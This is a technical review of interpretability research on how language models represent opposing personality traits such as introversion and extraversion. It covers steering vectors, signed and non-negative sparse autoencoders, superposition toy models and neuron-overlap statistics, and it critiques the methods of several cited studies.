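If the error is half as long as the true vector, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A measured cosine of −0.6 between two such vectors becomes −0.6 / 0.8 = −0.75. Researchers who estimate reliability by splitting their responses in half should correct for each half being noisier than the full sample. If the halves have a cosine of 0.8, the full sample has a reliability of about 0.89, and the corrected cosine is about −0.67.

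Using more responses reduces random error, but it doesn't remove differences caused by the wording of the prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors made with seven types of prompt. Vectors from different types often pointed in different directions, although no type clearly steered better than the others. An introversion vector from one set of prompts might therefore have a modest cosine with one from another set, however many responses went into each. Splitting the data by prompt instead of by response would reveal this. A cosine of −0.6 between introversion and extraversion would be stronger evidence that their directions are opposite if two introversion vectors from different prompts reached only 0.65 than if they reached 0.95.

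The correction for noise assumes that the errors in the two vectors are independent. They aren't independent if the researcher subtracts the same neutral sample from both poles, because any error in N appears in both a and b. This pushes the cosine upwards. Suppose the true vectors have length 1 and a cosine of −0.6, and the only error is in N, with length 0.5. With separate neutral samples, the measured cosine would be −0.6 / 1.25 = −0.48, and dividing by a reliability of 0.8 recovers −0.6. With a single neutral sample, the squared error adds 0.25 to the dot product, so the measured cosine is (−0.6 + 0.25) / 1.25 = −0.28. The correction turns this into −0.35, which is still much weaker than the true −0.6.

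Two unrelated traits would have a cosine of 0.2 under the same conditions, so the mistake can make independent poles look similar. The researcher can easily avoid this by splitting the neutral responses into two groups and using one for each pole, or by collecting enough responses that the error in N is negligible.

### Directions fitted to trait scores

Researchers can also use characters with a range of trait scores instead of contrasting prompts. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and to explain every answer briefly. They used the answers to score each character on each trait and the explanations as a description of the character. They then gave the model these descriptions, had it answer ten general questions in character,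 and recorded its activations.

For each trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and fitted a straight line to the averages:

score = w · activation + constant

The vector w is the trait's direction. Each trait has one at each layer, with high scores in one direction and low scores in the other.

A good fit to these data would prove little, because the regression has 8,192 adjustable numbers in w and at most 41 averages to fit, one for each possible total of ten items rated from 1 to 5. It could probably fit them perfectly even if someone shuffled the scores. Frising and Balcells therefore tested the directions on adjectives associated with high or low scores on each trait. The activations for the two kinds of adjective separated cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers. This is good evidence that the directions are related to personality beyond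 the questionnaire.

A direction that separates extraverted from introverted adjectives isn't evidence that the model represents the two traits as opposites. If the model had separate lively and quiet features, with extraverted adjectives at (1, 0) and introverted ones at (0, 1), the direction (1, −1) would still separate them perfectly, giving them values of 1 and −1. A regression will find such a direction because it is fitted only to predict one score from the activations.

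They also used the directions for steering. In one test, the model saw five extraverted statements and five introverted ones and had to choose the five that suited it best. Positive steering coefficients made it choose more extraverted statements, and negative ones made it choose more introverted statements. But because the model had to choose exactly five, each additional extraverted statement meant one fewer introverted statement, so the two counts would be perfectly opposed however the model represented the traits. In open-ended writing, the steering had little effect.

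Comparing characters who score low, middling and high on a trait would be a better test than checking whether the two ends can be separated. If the trait is a single line, the step from low to middling should point in the same direction as the step from middling to high. If extraversion and introversion are separate features, written as (extraversion, introversion), the first step might remove introversion, from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and the second might add extraversion, from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Those steps are at right angles. The middling characters would also be a good neutral baseline, because the model is playing a character in all three groups. Frising and Balcells fitted a straight line, which can't show a change in direction.

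Frising and Balcells found signs of a large component shared across traits. As an alternative to regression, they also looked for the direction of greatest variation in the activations for each trait, as Allbert and colleagues had done. These directions tended to be similar across traits and were nearly at right angles to the ones that predicted the trait scores. Most of the variation they captured was therefore shared, and had little to do with how much of a trait the character had. Frising and Balcells ask whether personality consists of independent factors or of a shared structure with small deviations.

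### Placing neutral between the poles

One method uses a neutral baseline and both poles but doesn't show the angle between the poles. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) wanted to measure a model's ordinary personality without depending on the wording of a questionnaire. They collected activations under a prompt that promotes the trait, a prompt that discourages it and a neutral prompt. A judge scored only the responses to the first two. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, estimates the neutral score from where the neutral activations fall on the line between the poles.

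For extraversion, the calculation starts with the vector from introverted to extraverted, E − I, and the vector from introverted to neutral, N − I. Projecting the second onto the first gives a coefficient:

c = (N − I) · (E − I) / |E − I|²

A coefficient of 0 puts neutral level with the introverted pole, and 1 puts it level with the extraverted pole. The program clips coefficients to this range, then finds the score that is the same fraction of the way from the introverted pole's judged score to the extraverted pole's. If introverted responses average 10 and extraverted ones 90, a coefficient of 0.4 gives neutral a score of 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

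The method's scores change little when the prompts change, which was one of Ma and colleagues' aims. Across ten sets of questions, interpolation gave Qwen-2.5-7B an extraversion score of 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.5, while scoring open-ended responses directly gave 58.8 with a standard deviation of 15.3. But stable scores can be wrong. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, interpolation gave 32.1 and direct scoring gave 12.1, a gap much larger than the variation in either. This may be because the judge's scores don't rise in proportion to the distance along the line, or because neutral isn't on the line.

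The projection can't distinguish these, because it discards the distance between neutral and the line. Suppose the two poles share a component of length 3 and differ from it by 1 in opposite directions. The cosine between them, measured from neutral, is then 0.8. If the lengths are swapped, the cosine is −0.8. Neutral projects onto the midpoint between the poles in both cases, so c is exactly 0.5 each time, even though neutral is three times as far from the line in the first case. Limiting c to the range from 0 to 1 also hides whether neutral lies beyond one of the poles, which a value such as 1.3 would have shown.

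Ma and colleagues note as a limitation that neutral may not lie on the axis if a trait's effects are curved or depend on context. Their mathematical argument that persona vectors are approximately linear assumes that trait scores change almost linearly with small shifts in activation. The argument is useful for working out what would follow from linearity, and they use it to derive a theorem about combining traits whose vectors have a negative cosine, but it can't establish that a real model's neutral state lies between two opposed poles.

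However, their procedure produces all three averages needed to check this. The cosine between the two pole vectors is negative when N is closer than the poles are to their midpoint, (E + I) / 2, positive when N is farther away, and zero when the distances are equal. Computing this cosine for the five traits would require no new responses, although separate neutral samples for the two poles would still be advisable.

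## One signed feature or two separate features?

A trait vector is an average over many tokens, so the angle between two trait vectors can't show whether both traits are ever present on the same token. Sparse autoencoders break the activation at each token into a sum of features. If a model has separate features for introversion and extraversion, a researcher can count how often both are active on the same token. However, the most common sparse autoencoders produce two features even when the model has a single quantity that can be positive or negative.

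### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations from one layer of a language model, leaving the model itself unchanged. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation of x:

z = f(Wx + c)

approximation = Dz + b

Training sets the numbers in W, c, D and b. The function f sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Together the columns form a dictionary, which usually has several times as many features as the activation has numbers. A feature fires on a token when its strength isn't zero.

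In a standard version, training minimises this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = |x − approximation|² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher approximation. Training uses no labels, so researchers name the features afterwards, often by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly.

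Most sparse autoencoders allow only feature strengths of zero or more. This suits a feature such as Hebrew script, which is either present or absent, but a single feature can't then represent both ends of a two-ended quantity. Suppose the model has a single axis with direction d, and its value is 2 on extraverted tokens and −2 on introverted ones. One feature would be enough if strengths could be negative. A non-negative autoencoder needs one feature along d and another along −d, and stores the two values as (2, 0) and (0, 2).

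These two features would never fire together. The strengths (3, 1) would also give the right activation, since 3d − d = 2d, but they add up to 4 instead of 2, so (2, 0) has the lower sparsity penalty. Because of this effect, called sign splitting, a researcher would find mutually exclusive introversion and extraversion features, although the model has only one axis.

If the dictionary is too small, one end of the axis may be missing altogether. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 128 signed axes, with positive values more common than negative ones. A non-negative autoencoder with 128 features captured some of the positive values and almost none of the negative ones. With 256 features, it captured both well. So if an autoencoder has a feature for extraversion but none for introversion, the reason could simply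 be that its dictionary is too small.

### Allowing negative strengths

In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue that sparsity doesn't require non-negative strengths. They derive three common choices of f (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) from a standard method for approximating a vector with few components. In each derivation, one condition limits or penalises the active features, and a separate condition forbids negative strengths. They drop the second condition from TopK to get their alternative, AbsTopK.

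The table applies all four to the same made-up encoder values: 2.0, 0.3, −1.5 and −0.2.

| Function | What it does | Resulting strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with an offset of 0.1 | Subtracts 0.1 from each value, then sets negative values to zero | 1.9, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 0.5 | Keeps values of at least 0.5 and sets the rest to zero | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | Keeps the two largest values, setting any negative ones to zero | 2.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |
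| AbsTopK, with k = 2 | Keeps the two values farthest from zero, along with their signs | 2.0, 0, −1.5, 0 |

Only AbsTopK keeps −1.5, the second-largest value in absolute terms. To show what keeping negative values allows, Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, "man" or "woman". One AbsTopK feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". This is only one example, and it involves single words, but it shows that a signed feature can represent both members of a contrasting pair.

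JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK autoencoders were trained on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and compared on seven probing and steering tasks. A table gives scores on six of the tasks at two layers of each model, which makes 48 comparisons. AbsTopK had the best score in 40, tied in one and lost in seven.

AbsTopK's most consistent advantage was in removing misleading correlations. In one version of this task, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using examples in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The researchers then switch off features to stop the classifier from relying on gender. AbsTopK scored highest at all eight layers, averaging 0.25, compared with 0.21 for JumpReLU and 0.19 for TopK, probably because switching off one signed gender feature removes both the male and female halves of the axis.

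Zhu and colleagues also used the features to steer models away from complying with harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3 4B, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, while JumpReLU reached 79.1 and TopK 78.2. A contrastive vector, which needs labelled examples, reached 80.6. AbsTopK also reduced general ability slightly less than the other two autoencoders did. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 77.3% to 75.9% with AbsTopK, and to 75.0% and 75.2% with the other two.

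These results support using signed features as a tool. They are weaker evidence that models contain many two-ended axes, because each AbsTopK feature can point along d or −d, which gives the dictionary twice as many directions as one of the same size with unsigned features. The extra directions may help even if the concepts along d and −d are unrelated.

### Opposite signs with unrelated meanings

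The autoencoder that Wieciech and colleagues propose also allows negative strengths, but instead of fixing the number of active features, it learns two thresholds for each feature. A feature fires with a positive strength if the activation's component along its direction is above the upper threshold, and with a negative strength if that component is below the lower one. Between the thresholds, the feature is off. The autoencoder calculates the size of the strength separately, so the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink it.

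They tested this on the feed-forward output, the attention output and the residual stream halfway through Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Each signed dictionary had 16,384 features, half as many as the non-negative dictionary they compared it with. With an average of 64 features active per token, the signed dictionaries explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variation in the activations than the non-negative ones.

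Signed features may have done as well with half the dictionary because many features in the larger dictionary never fired, rather than because the models' features mostly come in opposite pairs. For Pythia-1B's feed-forward output, the smaller dictionary had more working features. Nearly all of its 16,384 signed features were active, while about 74% of the features in the larger dictionary never fired, which left around 8,600 in use.

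Wieciech and colleagues then checked whether the two signs of a feature had opposite meanings. They chose 150 features that fired with both signs. For each, they collected 12 passages on which it was positive and 12 on which it was negative, and removed the labels. Two language models independently described each set and classified how the two sets were related. Their classifications matched for 135 features, and only two of those (1.5%) were classified as coherent opposites. Random pairings of passages produced none, and the difference was not statistically significant.

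They judged the two signs to be unrelated for 64% of the features, almost the same as the 65% for random pairings. The figure was 59% for AbsTopK features and 63% for pairs of non-negative features with nearly opposite directions. A cosine near −1 therefore doesn't show that two features are opposite in meaning.

The judges correctly labelled all four clear pairs of opposites included as a check. But both judges could at least partly interpret both signs of only 36% of the features, so they may have missed some real oppositions. The features were also sampled from all of a model's two-signed features, not just those related to personality, where opposite meanings might be more common. For example, one feature that did have opposite meanings separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

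A signed feature may join two unrelated things because this saves space in the dictionary. Suppose two features never occur together and have directions of length 1 with a cosine of c, where c is zero or negative. Wieciech and colleagues calculate the smallest average share of their squared length that is lost if a single line replaces both:

share lost = (1 + c) / 2

Merging two features into one signed feature loses nothing if they are exact opposites. The loss is 20% if their cosine is −0.6, and half if they are at right angles. For example, if a lively feature is (1, 0) and a quiet feature is (0, 1), the best single line runs along (1, −1). It approximates the lively feature as (0.5, −0.5) and the quiet one as (−0.5, 0.5). Training may still produce this poor approximation if the dictionary has too few features. A researcher would then find one feature running from quiet to lively, although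 the model has two.

The number of features an autoencoder finds therefore can't show whether two opposing traits are one signed feature or two separate features, because a non-negative autoencoder can split one axis into two features and a signed one can merge two features into one.

Signed features had opposite effects on the models' output. Wieciech and colleagues changed the strength of 146 of them in both directions and recorded how the probability of every possible next token changed. They scored each feature from −1 to 1, where 1 means that one change made tokens less likely in proportion to how much the other made them more likely. The features averaged 0.83. Equal and opposite moves along random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because both moves disrupted the output in similar ways. The nearly opposite pairs of non-negative features scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so those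 pairs didn't behave as two halves of one axis. The experiment shows that changing a signed feature in opposite directions can have opposite effects on the output, even if the things at its two ends are unrelated.

### Why a model might store two features on one line

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies small networks that store more features than they have dimensions, and it gives a reason to expect opposite directions. If two features rarely occur together, a network can store them as an antipodal pair with little interference.

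A simple version has two features with strengths a and b, neither of them negative, and room for only one number, h. The network stores the difference and reads each feature back by ignoring values of the wrong sign:

h = a − b

recovered a = max(h, 0)

recovered b = max(−h, 0)

If only a is present, with strength 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. It also recovers b exactly when only b is present. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network outputs (0.3, 0), so both values are too low by 0.5. The total squared error is always twice the square of the smaller strength.

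Suppose each feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, independently of the other, and its strength when present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average squared error is then:

sharing the line: p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

storing a and ignoring b: p × 1/3 = p/3

If each feature is present on 1% of tokens, sharing causes only 1% as much error as ignoring b. Sharing causes no error if the two are never present together, but if both are always present, sharing is no better than ignoring b.

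The argument applies to any two features, whatever they mean, as long as dimensions are scarce, the features seldom occur together, and later computations can ignore values of the wrong sign. Features for cheese and trains would share a line just as well as features for introversion and extraversion, and perhaps better, since stories often put a shy character and an outgoing one in the same scene.

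Some of this carries over to large models. Their feed-forward neurons can suppress values of the wrong sign, and they probably represent far more features than they have dimensions. But with thousands of dimensions, two features can have separate directions, nearly at right angles, and interfere only slightly. An antipodal pair therefore has much less advantage than it does in one dimension. Such pairs are possible in a large model, but the argument gives no reason to expect that any particular pair of traits will form one.

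Wieciech and colleagues used a similar toy problem to test their autoencoder. They placed pairs of opposite features around a circle and trained the autoencoder with one signed feature for each pair. This worked when only one pair was active at a time. When two or more were active, the autoencoder represented fewer than 5% of the pairs with a single clean feature, so they don't claim that the result extends to realistic activations. Because they placed the features opposite each other themselves, the experiment tests whether an autoencoder can find antipodal pairs, not whether a language model would create them.

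If a model stored introversion and extraversion as opposite directions on one line, strong introversion and slightly stronger extraversion on the same token would largely cancel, and the activation would be the same as for mild extraversion.

### A test for a pair of features

A researcher can distinguish one axis split in two from two separate features by taking a feature for each pole from a non-negative autoencoder, computing the cosine between their decoder directions, and counting how often they fire on the same token.

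| Cosine between the directions | Firing on the same token | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near −1 | Never | Two halves of one axis, or two features stored on one line |
| Near 0 | Sometimes | Two features that can occur together |
| Near 0 | Never, in text where both would be expected | Two mutually exclusive features |
| Near −1 | Often | A wasteful encoding by the autoencoder, such as (3, 1) for 2 |

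When the cosine between the two features' directions is near −1, the absence of joint firing adds little evidence. If one feature fires when the activation's component along d is above 1, and the other when it is below −1, they can't both fire at once. Counting how often they fire together is more informative when the directions are nearly perpendicular, because the geometry then allows joint firing.

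Counting how often both features fire together requires a large sample of text that gives both a chance to fire. If each feature fires independently on 1% of tokens, both will fire on about 1 token in 10,000, so finding no joint firing in 5,000 tokens is little evidence that the features exclude each other. Ordinary text may also contain few occasions for both, so a better sample would include passages that combine the two traits, such as a description of a shy person trying to be outgoing at a party. The researcher should also check the encoder's values before f sets the small ones to zero, because JumpReLU and TopK can both remove a weak feature that is active alongside a strong one.

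Even a cosine near −1 with no joint firing is not enough to show that two features are opposite poles of one trait, because most of the nearly opposite pairs that Wieciech and colleagues examined seemed unrelated. Steering with each feature should also strengthen its own pole, and the two should change next-token probabilities in opposite ways. The test is worth repeating with several autoencoders, since Zhu and colleagues note that two trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features.

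Intermediate cosines are harder to interpret because a component shared by two features raises the cosine between them, as it does with trait vectors. But an autoencoder may represent a shared topic, such as parties, as a separate feature, which would leave the two pole features more clearly opposed. Trait vectors lack this advantage because they mix everything that distinguishes a group of responses from its baseline.

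### Features for personality traits

Personality research has used sparse autoencoders mainly for steering. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* uses them to find and steer features, and it also labels situations by their most relevant Big Five traits.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, steered all five traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used an existing autoencoder for layer 19 with 32,768 features. To find features related to a trait, they had the model write 12,000 social-media updates that expressed the Big Five traits to different degrees, then compared activations for high and low levels of each trait. They averaged the activations in each group, passed both averages through the encoder, and subtracted:

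difference = encoder(high average) − encoder(low average)

Features with large positive differences went on a list of features that raise the trait, and those with large negative differences on a list of features that lower it. For extraversion, steering added the directions on the first list to the activation and subtracted those on the second.

Courtis and Hu find separate features for the high and low poles of each trait, but their method would produce two lists of features for almost any comparison, even one between unrelated topics like cheese and trains. Non-negativity would also split a single extraversion axis across the two lists. Courtis and Hu don't report the cosines between features on the two lists or how often those features fire together, so their results don't distinguish one axis from two.

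Encoding the averages could also hide some features. Suppose a feature fires only when its input is above 2. If its input is 10 for one text in ten and 0 for the rest, the average input is 1, so the feature is off in the encoded average even though it fired strongly on some texts. Encoding every text separately and then averaging the strengths would avoid this.

The steering changed the model's writing much more for some traits than for others. Language-model and human judges each compared steered and unsteered journal entries. The table gives the percentages that Courtis and Hu count as correct with high confidence.

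| Trait | Language-model judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

These results show that the features together affect the expression of at least some traits, but not that the two lists do different things. If a feature on the lowering list points along −d, subtracting it is the same as adding d, so this steering would work just as well on a split axis as on two separate features.

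The best settings for extraversion used nine raising features and four lowering ones, while conscientiousness used 18 and 21. Openness used 25 raising features, the maximum in the initial search range. Courtis and Hu suggest that extraversion may have a more compact representation than openness. But the search chose these numbers to make the text resemble examples of the trait without losing too much accuracy on a knowledge test, not to count the features the model uses for each pole. Unequal lists therefore don't rule out a split axis, which would put one half on each list, because a feature left off a list may have added little to one already there.

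Steering downwards made the text much less similar to examples of high conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, but had little effect for agreeableness. The agreeable and hostile poles may have separate features, or the unsteered text may already have been about as dissimilar to the agreeable examples as this measure could show. In a sample entry with extraversion turned down, the writer is too tired to talk to family and feels stuck in a routine. That is less sociable, but it sounds more like exhaustion than a preference for solitude.

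The nine features that raise extraversion and the four that lower it make 36 pairs. The autoencoder is already available, so a researcher could compute the cosine for each pair and count how often both features fire on the same existing update. Those updates were written to express particular levels of a trait, so the count should also include new ones in which the same person is outgoing in some ways and reserved in others.

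## Do opposing traits use different neurons?

The features in a sparse autoencoder depend on its training, but neurons are part of the model. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. A researcher can record which neurons fire when the model acts introverted and which fire when it acts extraverted, but deciding which neurons belong to which trait is harder.

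### Sorting neurons by pole

Deng and colleagues call their method NPTI (neuron-based personality trait induction). They gave Llama 3 8B a description of an extraverted or introverted person, followed by one of their open-ended questions, such as whether to join a group fitness class or exercise alone at home.

For every neuron, they calculated the share of generated tokens on which its output was above zero, called its activation probability. They then subtracted one pole's probability from the other's:

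δ = (probability when extraverted) − (probability when introverted)

A neuron went on the extraversion list if δ was above 10 percentage points, on the introversion list if it was below −10, and on neither list otherwise. This gave about 20,000 neurons per trait, roughly 4% of the total.

No neuron can be on both lists, whatever the model does, because δ can't be both above 10 and below −10. The method also has no neutral baseline, so neurons that behave quite differently can end up on the same list, as the table shows with made-up probabilities.

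| Neuron | Neutral | Extraverted | Introverted | δ | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | 30% | 25 | Extraversion |
| B | 10% | 60% | 45% | 15 | Extraversion |
| C | 10% | 60% | 55% | 5 | Neither |
| D | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | Extraversion |

Only neuron A fits the usual idea of an extraversion neuron. Both poles of the trait make B fire more often, and D doesn't respond to extraversion. Both poles have a large effect on C, but the method leaves C out because the effects are nearly equal.

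Deng and colleagues examined one neuron on the agreeableness list, number 12,975 in layer 15. Its output was mostly above zero when the model was agreeable and mostly just below zero when it was disagreeable. They compare it to a neuron in an older network whose positive and negative values tracked positive and negative sentiment. But Llama 3's neurons use the SiLU function, which never outputs less than about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative output is nearly inactive. This neuron could represent both traits with opposite signs, or it could respond only to agreeableness.

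### Raising one list and silencing the other

To make the model extraverted, Deng and colleagues raised the neurons on the extraversion list and silenced those on the introversion list:

raised value = old value + γ × (95th percentile of the neuron's output) × weight

silenced value = min(0, old value)

They set γ to 1.4. The weight increases with the size of δ, from 0.38 for a neuron at the 10-point threshold to 0.88 for one at 35 points. They swapped the lists to make the model introverted. They prompted the model to imagine being a real person but didn't mention a personality.

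A judge scored each pole from 1 to 5, and each trait's score was the sum of its two averages, with a maximum of 10. NPTI scored 9.86 for extraversion, 9.92 for neuroticism and 8.50 for openness. Its average over the five traits was 9.43, the same as for a detailed personality prompt. A prompt with a single adjective averaged 8.39, and a steering vector added at one layer averaged 8.20. NPTI had some side effects. For example, raising the activation of the neuroticism neurons reduced accuracy on a commonsense test from 76.5% to 69.5%, and the model's explanations sounded anxious and unsure.

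The lists clearly include neurons that affect personality. But Deng and colleagues always raised one list while silencing the other, so their results don't show what either list does alone. Raising the extraversion neurons might account for the whole effect, in which case the introversion list could contain neurons that have little to do with introversion. Testing this would require experiments that raise or silence only one list at a time.

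The judge would also need to score introversion separately. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but calculates a low pole's score as 6 minus the high pole's score.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

A fair test would compare each pole with neutral and make a separate list for each, so that a neuron could be on both. Suppose this produced 1,000 introversion neurons and 1,000 extraversion neurons, out of 100,000. If the lists were unrelated, each introversion neuron would have a 1% chance of also being on the extraversion list:

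expected overlap = 1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 10

The standard deviation is about 3, so chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16 shared neurons. Ten shared neurons give a Jaccard overlap of 10 / 1,990, or about 0.005. Two random lists would overlap just as little, so this low value is not evidence that the traits use separate neurons.

| Shared neurons | Jaccard overlap | Compared with chance | What it suggests |
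|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None of the expected 10 | The poles avoid each other's neurons |
| 10 | 0.005 | Equal | The lists are independent |
| 200 | 0.111 | 20 times | The poles share many neurons |

Deng and colleagues' lists for the two poles have no neurons in common, but only because the way they sorted the neurons made overlap impossible. If their 20,000 neurons were split evenly between the poles, two unrelated lists of that size would share about 218. Fewer than 1 in 20,000 pairs of random lists would share none, so zero overlap would be strong evidence of separation if the method allowed any other result.

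The calculation assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be on a list. If both lists came only from the same 20,000 neurons in the middle layers, they would share about 50 by chance, five times the number the calculation predicts. Researchers can account for this by shuffling the lists within each layer and counting the overlap again. They should also check how much each list overlaps with one for an unrelated trait, such as conscientiousness, because every personality prompt may activate neurons involved in playing a character.

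The overlap also depends on whether the lists include neurons that become less active. If two opposing traits change the same neurons in opposite directions, lists of all the neurons that change would overlap completely, but lists of only those that become more active would not overlap at all.

### Neurons for different traits

*Psychological Concept Neurons* does compare overlap with chance, but between the Big Five traits rather than between the two poles of one trait. The researchers gave several models the 60 statements in the BFI-2 and asked which trait each one described. They also trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the trait from the last token's activation. The classifier's accuracy rose sharply in the early layers, levelled off about a fifth of the way through the model and stayed high to the end.

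To find neurons for extraversion, the researchers ranked the 60 statements by how strongly each one activated a neuron, then scored the neuron by how close the extraversion statements were to the top. In Llama 3 8B, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait were most common in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. The researchers then compared the top 10% of neurons for each trait. Every pair of traits had a Jaccard overlap far below the value of about 0.053 expected for two random lists of this size.

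The ranking accounts for some of this, because extraversion and agreeableness statements can't both fill the top places. A neuron that scores very high for one trait will therefore tend to score low for the other, even if its activity is random. The researchers note that they looked for neurons that distinguish one trait from the rest, not for neurons that several traits share.

The study doesn't compare the high and low poles of any trait. The BFI-2 counts statements about being outgoing or quiet as extraversion items, with the quiet ones scored in reverse. A neuron that responded only to outgoing statements would get a worse score because the quiet ones would rank low. The method therefore favours neurons that respond to sociability as a topic, which the two poles may share. Half the items for each trait are reversed, so researchers could use the same data to compare the poles, although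 six statements for each is very few.

The researchers also tested whether changing the neurons affected the probe's predictions. At layer 16, they changed the 30% of neurons most selective for a trait, using only statements the probe had classified correctly. Boosting set the target trait's neurons to their 99th percentile, and suppressing set the original trait's neurons to their 1st percentile. For some traits, doing both moved the prediction to the target trait in more than 80% of attempts.

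They also tried boosting and suppressing separately, which Deng and colleagues did not. Boosting alone moved predictions towards the target and seldom towards any other trait. Suppressing alone spread them across traits, with about one reaching the target for every four that went to another wrong trait. Random switching would give one for every three, so suppression seems to have removed the original trait without adding a particular replacement. Silencing introversion neurons might likewise make a model less introverted without making it extraverted, though this experiment tested different traits rather than opposite poles of one trait.

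The effects were weaker when the model had to write the name of the trait. In this test, the researchers changed 30% of the neurons across the whole model, and the best success rates were around 50%. Changing only layer 16 had almost no effect. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce, and when the researchers tried to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality (the BFI-2's name for neuroticism), the model often wrote "Extraversion" instead.

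Five lists that each contain 30% of a model's neurons must overlap, because they add up to 150%. The steering results therefore don't show that each trait has its own neurons. Writing the word "Extraversion" is also very different from acting extraverted.

### Opposed political views

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) includes one opposed pair, conservative and liberal. Its 14 sets of statements, written by a language model, cover the Big Five, five ethical positions and four political views. Each set has 300 statements that match the viewpoint and 300 that don't. The researchers ran the statements through Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B, and recorded the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers.

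Matching and non-matching statements were farthest apart in the last third of the layers. For extraversion in Llama 3, the distance between the two groups rose from 0.38 near the start to 27.5 at the end. Some of this increase may only reflect activations growing larger, since every layer adds to the residual stream. The silhouette score, which measures separation regardless of size and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.58 to 0.79, so the statements were already fairly well separated in the early layers.

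*Psychological Concept Neurons* attributes its own earlier result to the difference between recognising a trait and expressing it, but Cintas and colleagues' models were also only reading statements. Another possibility is that models represent which trait a statement is about before they represent which pole of the trait it describes. The probes had to identify the trait, while Cintas and colleagues compared outgoing statements with quiet ones. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also measured separation differently.

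To look for overlap, Cintas and colleagues applied a method called Deep Scan to the 4,096 numbers in the activation at Llama 3's last layer, rather than to feed-forward neurons. For each number, Deep Scan calculates how often non-matching statements give a higher value than a matching statement does. It then searches for the group of numbers and statements with the most unusual values. Cintas and colleagues call the selected numbers salient activations.

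| Topic | Number of viewpoints | Salient for all of them | Salient for only one (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 4 | 386 (9.4%) | 84–227 |
| Ethics | 5 | 719 (17.6%) | 15–57 |
| Personality | 5 | 312 (7.6%) | 62–209 |

Cintas and colleagues conclude that political views have more distinct representations than ethical positions do. The large overlap in ethics fits with Xu and Sun's finding that Kantian and utilitarian vectors are nearly parallel. But the 9.4% for politics is the overlap between all four views, including opposition to immigration and to LGBTQ rights, not the overlap between conservatism and liberalism alone. Cintas and colleagues note in a figure caption that those two have the largest overlap in the group, which is hard to reconcile with their abstract's statement that conservatism and liberalism seem to occupy more distinct regions.

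The overlap in the table could also arise by chance. Four unrelated lists would have 9.4% of the numbers in common if each contained about 55% of them, and five would have 17.6% in common if each contained about 71%. The table's percentages are evidence of sharing only if the lists were shorter than that.

The non-matching statements are neither a neutral baseline nor simply the opposite view. For example, "Women should be subservient to men" is a non-matching statement for liberal, but it doesn't appear in the conservative set. For the Big Five, statements such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much" serve only as the comparison for extraversion, so there is no separate introversion list. Cintas and colleagues didn't change any activations and describe their results as correlations.

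### The same pole in different situations

A low overlap between introversion and extraversion neurons would mean little if two lists of extraversion neurons also overlapped little. Wei and colleagues divided Deng and colleagues' questions into 30 topics, such as travel, money and work, and applied NPTI's rule to each topic separately in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

Each topic was represented by a vector with the activation probabilities of the listed neurons and zeros for the rest. When these vectors were reduced to a few dimensions and plotted, the most distant topics within a single trait were about as far apart as different traits. Similar topics tended to be close together, which suggests that the variation wasn't just noise.

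The zeros probably exaggerate the differences between topics. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of extraverted tokens in both travel and work questions, but δ is 10.5 points for travel and 9.5 for work. Its entry is then 60% for travel and zero for work, although its behaviour has hardly changed. The share of neurons on the lists in any one layer differed between topics by at most 2.23 percentage points, but lists with similar numbers of neurons in each layer can still contain different neurons.

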